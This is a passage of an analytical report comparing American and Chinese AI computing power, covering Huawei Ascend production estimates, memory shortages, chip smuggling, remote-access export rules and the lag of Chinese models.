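| Source | 2025 | 2026 | Memory assumed for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | Chinese HBM only |
| Bloomberg, via Particle.news | about 300,000 (910C only) | 600,000 (910C only) | Not stated |
| Notebookcheck | – | about 1 million (910C only) | HBM and dies both scarce |
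| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Chinese, stockpiled and smuggled HBM, plus slower memory |

The lowest estimate for 2026, from SemiAnalysis, and the highest, from Epoch, are closer than they look. Epoch's total of 1.5 million consists of 750,000 950PRs with slower memory, 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled HBM, 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM and 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM. The 240,000 with Chinese HBM are close to SemiAnalysis's whole estimate. However, SemiAnalysis was counting 910Cs, which use eight stacks of HBM each, while the 950DT uses four, so Epoch assumes only about half as much Chinese HBM. SemiAnalysis also thought slower memory was unsuitable for leading language models, and did not foresee that Huawei would use it in half of its accelerators.

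Epoch's total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million units. The match is only limited support, because Epoch's figure of 750,000 950PRs comes from a report of Huawei's own shipping plan. If Huawei misses that plan, both totals will be too high. Epoch's estimate would require about 3 million logic dies, nearly twice the 1.6 million in Bloomberg's report. The plan Bloomberg described may be out of date, because the report appeared before the 950PR went into mass production.

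Few figures exist for other Chinese designers. A Reuters source said Iluvatar CoreX had doubled its shipments to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to 100,000 units in 2026. Cambricon ranks second among ByteDance's domestic suppliers, behind Huawei and ahead of Iluvatar, so it probably supplies more than 100,000 units, unless the ranking is by value. Cambricon has raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30%, which suggests it is also short of memory. These companies will compete with Huawei for CXMT's output, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of that output to fall from 75% in 2026 to 70% in 2027.

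Epoch's assumptions also allow a rough estimate for 2027. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to be using 55,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of that year. If production grows steadily and yields stay the same, Huawei would get about 3.5 to 4 times as much Chinese HBM in 2027 as in 2026. That would be enough for 800,000 to 1 million of the 96 GB version of its 950DT accelerator, or 550,000 to 650,000 of the 144 GB version.

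Huawei will have no stockpile left to add to this. It could make about 750,000 accelerators in 2026 with HBM from all sources, but that number could fall in 2027 even if CXMT meets its targets, unless yields improve or smuggling increases. Huawei does not seem to be counting on CXMT alone. According to Stan, it has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves.

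## How the computing power of the United States and China compares

In 2026 Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI accelerators as Nvidia, with less than 4% of the computing power, according to Epoch AI. Other published comparisons of the two countries put US computing power at anywhere from about three times to more than 25 times China's, mostly because they count different things.

### Converting chips into a common unit

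Analysts usually convert accelerators into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia accelerator that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses this method:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × 8-bit speed of each chip / 8-bit speed of an H100

An H100 performs about 2 petaflops at 8-bit precision (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). Huawei's Ascend 950 performs 1 petaflop, so it counts as half an H100. The older Ascend 910C cannot natively process 8-bit floating-point numbers, so Epoch compares the chips' 16-bit speeds instead and rates the 910C at about 0.8 of an H100. By these measures, Huawei's expected 2026 output is about 880,000 H100-equivalents, with 540,000 from 950s and 340,000 from 910Cs. Epoch puts Nvidia's output at 23 million H100-equivalents, 26 times as much.

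Comparing computing power at different precisions can badly distort the ratio. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* compared China's target of 300 exaflops for a national computing network (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops) with 8,840 exaflops at leading American AI labs, about 30 times as much. The American figure is based on 2.21 million H100s running at 4 petaflops each, a speed the chip reaches only at 8-bit precision and with a shortcut that skips zeros. CSIS does not give a precision for the Chinese target. If it was 16-bit without the shortcut, the comparable American total would be about 2,200 exaflops, or about seven times the Chinese target.

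These are all peak speeds, and Huawei's chips seem to fall further short of their peak than Nvidia's. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites tests by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in which the 910C did 60% as much work as an H100, although it has about 80% of the H100's processing power on paper. If all of Huawei's 2026 output lost a quarter of its relative performance, it would equal about 660,000 H100s, or under 3% of Nvidia's output.

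That correction is rough because it comes from one company's tests of an older chip. Much of the loss is in software, which can improve. Epoch cites measurements showing that a software change raised output nearly fivefold on one type of Nvidia rack. But Huawei's software still needs much improvement. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

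### Chips made, owned and located

The gap also depends on how an analyst assigns chips to a country. The table compares chips by who makes them, who owns them and where they are.

| What is counted | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in 2026 | 23 million H100-equivalents (Nvidia only) | 880,000 (Huawei only) | 26 |
| Owned at the end of 2025 | More than 70% of the world total (five companies) | Just over 5% | about 14 |
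| Located there, sold since 2022 | 72% of the world total | About 10% | about 7 |

The ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and the location figures from its *Geopolitics of AI*. The five American companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google alone owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, which is a quarter of the world total and several times what all Chinese companies together officially own.

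According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost every leading AI chip. Analysts credit chips such as Nvidia's to the United States because American companies design them and the US government decides who may buy them.

China's share of computing power is larger when chips are counted by location than by owner, probably because the ownership count leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median to what Chinese companies officially own would raise their share from 5% to about 8%. China's share is also larger in both counts than in 2026 production, because the counts include Nvidia chips it bought legally in earlier years.

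Any total for China may be too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

CSIS estimated a much smaller gap because it counted chips without adjusting for performance. It expected the United States to have 14.3 million accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. But 1.9 million of the Chinese total were chips such as the H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with export rules. By McGuire's figures, an H20 has less than a sixth of the performance of an H100, so 1.9 million of them equal about 300,000 H100s. CSIS also expected 1.9 million Ascends in 2024 and 2025, but Huawei shipped about 1.3 million.

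The computing power a country owns or hosts is a better guide to what it can do with AI today than the number of chips it produces. Chip production is more useful for judging Chinese lithography, because a domestic scanner can only add to the chips China makes itself.

### Ascend and Nvidia, chip by chip

Huawei and Nvidia have published product plans. The table gives chip speeds at 4-bit precision, which is useful for running trained models. The speeds for Rubin and the later Ascends are calculated from ratios that Epoch reports, and those for Rubin Ultra are Epoch's median estimates.

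| Chip | Shipping | 4-bit petaflops | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 13.5 | 8 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 2 | 4 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Second half of 2026 | about 35 | 22 |
| Ascend 960 | Late 2027 | about 4 | – |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2028 | about 38 | about 31 |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | about 8 | 14.4 |

The B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950DT. The gap will grow to about 17 times in 2027, when Rubin will be widely available and the 950DT will still be Huawei's best chip for most of the year. McGuire and Epoch both emphasise the 17-fold gap, but it may be a peak. If Huawei keeps to its plan and Rubin Ultra is only slightly faster than Rubin, the gap will fall to about nine times in early 2028 and below five times when the 970 arrives. Nvidia's next design, Feynman, would then widen it again.

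Product plans also change. In an earlier interview, ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire expected Nvidia's best chip of 2027 to be 26 times as fast as Huawei's, but Rubin Ultra's densest systems have since been delayed to 2028. The time lag between the two companies' chips is a steadier measure than the ratio of their speeds. Huawei's 970 will be the first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, so Huawei will still be about four years behind.

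Lithography accounts for only part of the performance gap between Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's 950. The B300 has two dies, each nearly the largest a scanner can print, with about twice the total area of the 950's two dies. The remaining factor of about three comes from denser transistors, faster clocks, a higher power limit and better circuit design. But Huawei probably chose smaller dies because SMIC's yields are poor, so manufacturing limits affect area as well as density.

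The 950 is rated lower than the 910C, which McGuire takes as a possible sign that SMIC is struggling. However, the 950 has 40% less silicon, and its computing power per square millimetre is about the same. It is also faster at 8-bit floating-point work, at about 1 petaflop compared with the 910C's 0.8.

Huawei is slightly closer to Nvidia in memory bandwidth than in computing power. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a model can generate its answers. All of Huawei's 2026 accelerators together could move about 3.9 million terabytes a second. If every Nvidia chip made that year were a B300, Nvidia would have 12 times as much total bandwidth as Huawei and about 15 times as much 8-bit computing power.

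### Huawei's share of Nvidia's output

McGuire estimated that Huawei's annual output of computing power would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This was the high case, with twice as many Huawei chips as the median case.

| Year | Huawei, median case | Huawei, high case | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 6.75 million |
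| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 10.1 million |

In the median case, Huawei's share was under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. McGuire called the high case very aggressive, but for 2025 it almost exactly matches the shipments Patel and colleagues estimate. Many of those shipments depended on stockpiled foreign dies and memory, so the match does not show that Chinese factories could produce as much. At 8-bit precision, these shipments provide about 6% as much computing power as Nvidia's, slightly above McGuire's figure.

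Epoch estimates 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026, halfway between the two cases. Nvidia's 5.9 million is below McGuire's assumption, so Huawei's share is still close to the 4% in the high case.

The weakest part of Epoch's 2026 estimate is the performance of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would provide 23 million H100-equivalents only if about a quarter of them were Rubins. But Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter, according to Epoch AI. If Nvidia shipped only B300s all year, its total would be about 13 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's share would be nearly 7%. Huawei's true share is probably between 4% and 7%, depending on how quickly Rubin shipments grew in the autumn.

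McGuire's 2% figure for 2027 assumes that both Nvidia and Huawei will make more chips than now seems likely. Four million Ascend 950s would equal about 2 million H100s, so a 2% share implies that Nvidia makes about 100 million H100-equivalents. Epoch does not expect Nvidia to reach that level until 2028. Huawei is also unlikely to make 4 million chips. Chinese memory might support 800,000 to 1 million 950DTs in 2027, and Huawei could perhaps again make 750,000 950PRs, which use slower memory. Together they would provide 780,000 to 880,000 H100-equivalents. If Nvidia's output grows by a factor of 2 to 2.5, Huawei's share would be 1.4 to 1.9%. McGuire's 2% may therefore be nearly right, because the two overestimates largely cancel out.

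Adding other companies would probably lower China's share. McGuire estimates that Google's chips alone provided about a third as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025. Cambricon would add only 12% to the high estimate for Huawei. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's processors reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Huawei will make all year.

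### Splitting the gap into chips, performance and money

The 26-fold gap in 2026 output equals the gap in the number of chips multiplied by the gap in performance per chip. It also equals the gap in spending on chips multiplied by the gap in computing power per dollar.

Epoch puts the price of a B300 at about $40,000 and assumes $20,000 for a 950DT, which now looks too low. The calculation below instead uses 250,000 yuan ($37,000) for a 950DT and 80,000 yuan (about $12,000) for a 950PR, the September prices from Reuters that showed how scarce HBM had become. It also assumes $20,000 for a 910C and $40,000 for every Nvidia chip.

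| | Nvidia | Huawei | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made | 5.9 million | 1.5 million | 3.9 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 3.9 | 0.59 | 6.6 |
| Cost of all chips | $236 billion | $29 billion | 8.1 |
| H100-equivalents per $1 billion | 97,000 | 30,000 | 3.2 |

Both 3.9 × 6.6 and 8.1 × 3.2 come to about 26. If Rubin chips raised Nvidia's average price to $50,000, the money ratio would be 10 and the ratio per dollar would be 2.6, so the product would still be about 26.

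If Huawei made as many chips as Nvidia, Nvidia's would still provide 6.6 times as much computing power. If Chinese buyers spent as much as Nvidia's customers, and Huawei could sell them 12 million Ascend chips at today's prices, the gap would shrink to 3.2 times. China does not have enough memory to make that many, so most of the extra money would raise prices instead.

### Spending and the largest sites

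American companies spend far more than Chinese ones. Visuals for Humans' *Who Owns the Future*, a graphics site's summary of company figures, puts investment by the five biggest cloud companies at $443 billion in 2025 and $645 billion in 2026. A separate measure in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives these figures some support. Spending on computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, or more than $400 billion a year. The cloud companies' total should be higher because they also build abroad and invest in other things.

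China's largest reported plan is much smaller. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the state planning agency is drafting a five-year programme worth 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion). The programme would link datacentres into a single national network by 2028, run mostly by the state companies China Mobile and China Telecom. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology, including AI chips. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the amount could change because the plan is still a draft.

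The plan averages $59 billion a year, about 9% of what the American companies expect to spend in 2026. This would add to spending by Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. McGuire reports that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much as Chinese ones in late 2025, and that Goldman Sachs expected this to rise to nine times by 2027. At those ratios, the Chinese companies would spend $72 billion to $92 billion a year. If none of that overlaps with the state plan, American spending would be four to five times China's total.

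McGuire blames low Chinese spending mainly on the lack of chips to buy. Lower income is probably another reason, since Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

A Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia suggests how much computing power the state plan might buy. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images and other evidence that the site cost $6.4 billion and holds Ascend chips with the computing power of 81,000 H100s. At that cost, the plan's $295 billion would buy about 3.7 million H100-equivalents over five years, which is two months of Nvidia's 2026 output. The next building at Horinger, which will use the 950DT, seems to cost more per unit of computing power. At its cost, the plan would buy only about 2.1 million H100-equivalents. The faster Ascends due in 2027 and 2028 could improve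 on both figures.

Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI datacentre in the world. This implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. An American site had reached 80,000 H100-equivalents by August 2024, two years before Horinger did. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months, passing 300,000 in June 2025. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028.

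### Why more electricity does not close the gap

China has been adding hundreds of gigawatts of generating capacity a year, far more than the United States. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes energy supply and transmission as the core limit on datacentres outside China, and US chip restrictions as a limit on total computing power within China.

Chinese AI chips need little of this new electricity. Horinger's computing equipment uses 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch's figures for the planned 950DT building imply about 3.6 kilowatts for each. At these rates, all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need 2 to 3 gigawatts, plus some for cooling. Doubling China's electricity supply would not increase the number of accelerators it has.

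China's plentiful power makes it easier to use inefficient chips and to keep older ones running for longer. A B300 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, and Epoch says a datacentre uses roughly twice the rated power of its chips, which works out to about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Ascends need two to three times as much electricity for the same work, which a country short of power might not be able to accept.

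Cheaper electricity saves little money. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the equipment at Horinger uses about $1,500 of electricity a year for each H100-equivalent, which cost $79,000 to build. Free electricity for five years would save less than a tenth of the construction cost.

### What limits the United States

American companies can get far more chips but have more trouble powering them. On the same assumptions about power, the 5.9 million chips Nvidia makes in 2026 would need about 17 gigawatts. If 72% of them go to the United States, as in recent years, American datacentres will need about 12 gigawatts of new supply for Nvidia's chips alone. Rhodium Group calls for faster permits and grid connections, and for more factories making grid and generating equipment. Sales figures for American computing power include chips that can't run yet because they are waiting for a grid connection. More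 efficient chips need less power for the same computing, which is partly why the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for electrical capacity has doubled every ten months.

Packaging could also limit the number of chips. TSMC plans to increase its largest AI packages from 5.5 times the area of a full-size die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. A 300 mm wafer has room for at most 14 of the smaller packages or five of the larger ones. Each package will have more computing power, but TSMC will need much more packaging capacity to keep the number of chips rising.

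High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce in the United States as well as in China. Epoch assumes that Nvidia will take 52% of the world's HBM in 2026, yet Nvidia is reportedly considering versions of Rubin Ultra with as little as 192 gigabytes of memory, compared with the terabyte in earlier reports. But Epoch estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers.

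Money may become a tighter limit. In June 2026, Epoch found that investment by the five largest American cloud companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or use savings. In an August study of Anthropic, Epoch concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. Even if a lack of finance halved Nvidia's output, Nvidia would still produce 13 times as much computing power as Huawei.

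A disruption in Taiwan could cut American supply much more suddenly, because few factories elsewhere could replace TSMC's. Huawei's newer chips would be less directly affected because SMIC makes them. But the wider Chinese economy would also suffer, and Epoch estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the American economy.

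## Larger clusters, imported chips and rented capacity abroad

Chinese AI companies can get more computing power without waiting for better lithography. They can link many weak chips together, buy or smuggle American chips, rent datacentres abroad, and build models that need less calculation. American chips have helped most so far. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

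### Linking more weak chips

Thousands of accelerators share the work of training a large model and must exchange results at every step. If the network is slow, they spend much of their time waiting. Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them with a fast network, so they can work almost like one large machine.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 spreads 384 Ascend 910Cs over 16 racks. SemiAnalysis compared it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which fits 72 chips into one rack. Huawei has since announced much larger systems, called SuperPoDs. The SuperPoD figures below are the ones Huawei gave in September 2025, converted to H100-equivalents.

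| System | Accelerators | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 180 | 145 kW |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 300 | 560 kW |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD (planned for late 2026) | 8,192 | about 4,100 | – |
| Atlas 960 SuperPoD (planned for late 2027) | 15,488 | about 15,000 | – |

The CloudMatrix has 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's rack but draws 3.9 times as much electricity, or 2.3 times as much for the same work. Part of the extra power goes to the network. Nvidia's 72 chips are close enough together to use copper cables, which carry very fast signals for only a metre or two. Huawei's racks are further apart, so the CloudMatrix needs 6,912 optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light and back. More parts also mean more breakdowns. If 1% of the modules failed each year, a CloudMatrix would lose more than one a week, and each failure could interrupt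 a training run.

A SuperPoD is large even by American standards, but its chips are much slower. At 4-bit precision, the 8,192 chips of the Atlas 950 version together have about the same peak speed as six or seven of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks. Five cloud companies were already receiving those racks in November, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

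CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* says US officials underestimated this approach when they wrote the chip controls, and calls it "radically inefficient, perhaps, but an effective workaround". Huawei can fill a single cluster with chips taken from elsewhere, but the approach cannot work for the whole country because those chips are then unavailable to other clusters. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, enough for 39 Atlas 950 SuperPoDs. Huawei has also announced a "SuperCluster" of 64 SuperPoDs, which would need about 524,000 chips, more than the expected output for 2026. A better network can get more useful work from China's chips by reducing the time they spend waiting, but it can't raise their combined peak speed.

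### Buying Nvidia's chips

In December 2025, President Trump said the United States would let Nvidia sell its H200 to China. The H200 calculates as fast as an H100 and has more and faster memory. A rule in January 2026 allowed officials to license such sales case by case, up to the performance of the H200 and a comparable AMD chip. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. That many chips would provide more computing power than all the accelerators Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

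Far fewer have arrived, mainly because of Beijing. In July, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they said how many they wanted and why. The total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency.

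A week later, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, a tenth of what the United States had cleared each of them to buy. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), Beijing wants the companies to keep their H200s outside the mainland to protect domestic chipmakers, but lets them ship the chips to Hong Kong.

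Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run most of the H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Each chip draws about 0.7 kilowatts, or about 1.4 including its share of the rest of the datacentre. One company's full allowance of 100,000 chips would therefore need about 140 megawatts, nearly as much as the computing equipment at Huawei's large site in Inner Mongolia.

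The 20,000 chips delivered by August provide about 2% as much computing power as Huawei's 2026 output. Even 200,000 would provide less than a quarter as much. Nvidia doesn't seem to expect large sales there soon, since its forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 assumes no revenue from datacentre computing chips in China.

Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips exceed the January limit, and Congress is trying to keep them out of China by law. The two AI chip bills in the pending defence bill are probably the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which both have bipartisan support, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

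### Smuggling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied for years that his company's chips were being smuggled into China. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). His admission is more credible because it hurts Nvidia's case for looser controls. But he did not estimate how many chips were involved, and he insisted that Nvidia had followed the law.

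Most of the questions about smuggling concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based datacentre company that bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating it. Nvidia later tried to check the servers, many of which stay in boxes for weeks or months before installation, and got the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look in every box. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Five days after the hearing, the Justice Department linked the company to a multibillion-dollar smuggling scheme (Farrell, 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*).

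Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) added up diverted or missing chips from indictments and news investigations and found nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch's median estimate of the total is 660,000, which would be about a third of all the computing power in China. This estimate is higher because it allows for undetected smuggling.

Trade records provide a partial check. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference consisted entirely of servers costing $40,000 per H100-equivalent, it would account for 80,000 H100-equivalents, or about an eighth of the median. Malaysia is only one route, and ordinary errors in customs data could explain part of the difference.

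Some buyers seem to do little to hide their purchases. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records to identify universities and research institutes that probably obtained restricted Nvidia chips directly.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use American chips that Nvidia cannot legally sell them, as long as the chips stay outside China. A datacentre operator in Malaysia, for example, buys Nvidia servers, and engineers in Beijing or Hangzhou run training jobs on them over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for buyers who want to avoid the controls. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chair, Tim Scott, names Singapore, Malaysia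 and Thailand as places where Chinese developers reportedly do this.

Published estimates imply that Chinese companies rent roughly 300,000 to 450,000 H100-equivalents, though nobody has a firm count. Epoch's numbers suggest that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production at the end of 2025, plus the 660,000 smuggled ones. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up "almost half" of the total, which would require about that many rented chips. These estimates were made at different times, so the result shows only the likely scale.

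The United States closed much of this route in November 2026. BIS (2026), the export-control agency in the US Commerce Department, said its new rule would stop Chinese companies from using datacentres in third countries to get round the controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes how it works:

- Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a datacentre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China.
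- Computing power is significant above a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.
- Linked datacentres count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading a customer's work over several connected sites.
- Datacentres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.
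- Most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, with an exception for American-owned customers.

An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000 at 8-bit precision, so the limit is about 750 H100s or, at 4-bit precision, just over 220 of Nvidia's newer B300s. A start-up could do useful work within that limit, but it is too low for training a leading model.

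The rule controls the movement of chips, so it does not seem to cover Chinese customers who rent chips located in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department power over remote use. The House passed it in January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that enforcing the limits on remote access, stopping smuggling and cancelling the H200 licences would widen the American lead in computing power in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. This compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies, including chips they rent. If the American total stayed the same, the amount available to Chinese companies would have to halve, which agrees with Grunewald's estimate that about half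 of it depends on these routes. Full enforcement is unlikely, however, and Rhodium expects a muddled compromise.

### Concentrating chips and making models cheaper

A country with few chips could give most of them to one laboratory. China has enough for at least one very large training run. A common approximation gives the number of operations needed to train a model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × tokens in the training data

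DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) for each token (a short piece of text) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training on that scale takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Huawei's Inner Mongolian site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. In 90 days at 40% of peak speed, it could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to train V3 about 75 times.

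That assumes the chips run reliably, but DeepSeek has failed to complete a training run on Ascends. A laboratory also needs chips for experiments before a large run and for serving users afterwards. If one laboratory took most of China's chips, Alibaba, ByteDance and others would have fewer for their own customers and research. Even with every accelerator Huawei makes in 2026, a laboratory would have less computing power than SpaceX's Colossus 2, a single American site.

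Chinese developers have used efficient models to do more with the computing power they have. DeepSeek's V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which is divided into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, which cuts the calculation by a factor of 18 compared with using them all. DeepSeek said the main training took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened for China. The same run would take about five months on the roughly 750 H100s that a foreign datacentre can still provide to Chinese customers without the new licence.

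Mixture-of-experts models save calculation but not memory. All 671 billion parameters must be stored close to the processor, because any of them may be needed for the next token. At 8 bits each they take 671 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of nearly five of the larger version of the Ascend 950DT. The method therefore does little to relieve China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which is scarcer there than logic dies. American companies can also copy the method, and DeepSeek has published the details.

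### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Analysts usually measure the lag as the number of months between a Chinese model's release and the release of the first American model that scored as well on the same tests. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, put the average from 2023 to the end of 2025 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the lag may grow to as much as nine months.

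A few months may seem too short for such a large gap in computing power. One reason is that computing power and training methods both improve very quickly. If developers in both countries use equally good methods, the lag can be estimated as:

lag in years = ln(ratio of computing power) / ln(yearly growth in effective computing power)

Suppose the largest training runs use four times as many operations each year, and better methods cut the operations needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. Effective computing power then grows twelvefold a year, and a developer with a seventh as much computing power as its rival would be about nine months behind. If growth slowed to sixfold a year, the same shortage would put it 13 months behind. These estimates are rough because laboratories divide their chips differently between training, experiments and customers.

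The measured lag probably understates the real one. American companies have stronger models that they have not released. Chinese developers can also train their models on the answers of American ones. This practice, called distillation, improves their scores without giving them the ability to make the same advances themselves. Ahmed names export controls, China's immature chip systems and a crackdown on distillation as reasons the lag may grow. Developers everywhere can also tune a model to do well on popular tests.

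Chinese developers have openly acknowledged the shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. A year later, DeepSeek wrote in its paper on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than the best American models because it was trained with less computing power. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could put a great deal into research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at under 20%. These companies have a reason to blame weaker models on a chip shortage, but DeepSeek had less reason to play down its own model in a technical paper.

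### Whether the chip controls made China more self-reliant

Huang and others who oppose tighter controls argue that such controls push China to make its own chips sooner, and that selling American chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on them. Some evidence supports this. Chinese companies that once bought almost everything from Nvidia now buy Ascends and other domestic chips, which gives Huawei money and experience. James (2026) argues in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the H200 arrived too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had already taken over the Chinese market.

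The H200 is also the best evidence against the argument. The United States was willing to sell, and Kessler even pressed his staff to approve licences faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Beijing then limited purchases to protect its own chipmakers. As long as it does, American sales can't create much dependence, because China would import enough to relieve its worst shortages and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei.

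Because memory is scarce, more demand mostly raises Huawei's prices for now, but over several years the extra revenue can pay for new factories. The controls have therefore probably reduced China's current computing power while improving its chances of making more later.

Whether that is a good exchange for the United States depends partly on how soon AI systems can do most of the work of building their successors. Rhodium Group describes this as the central disagreement. Supporters of strict controls, including the American AI company Anthropic, think whoever leads at that point could gain a decisive advantage, which would make the next few years matter most. Huang expects slower, more ordinary progress. If he is right, an independent Chinese chip industry in the 2030s could harm the United States more than a temporary lead helped it.

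## Forecasts of when domestic machines could change the comparison

The most detailed public forecast is that Chinese lithography machines will make advanced chips in volume in the 2030s. Other forecasters give dates before 2030, but mostly for easier milestones, such as a working machine or one that prints 28 nm chips.

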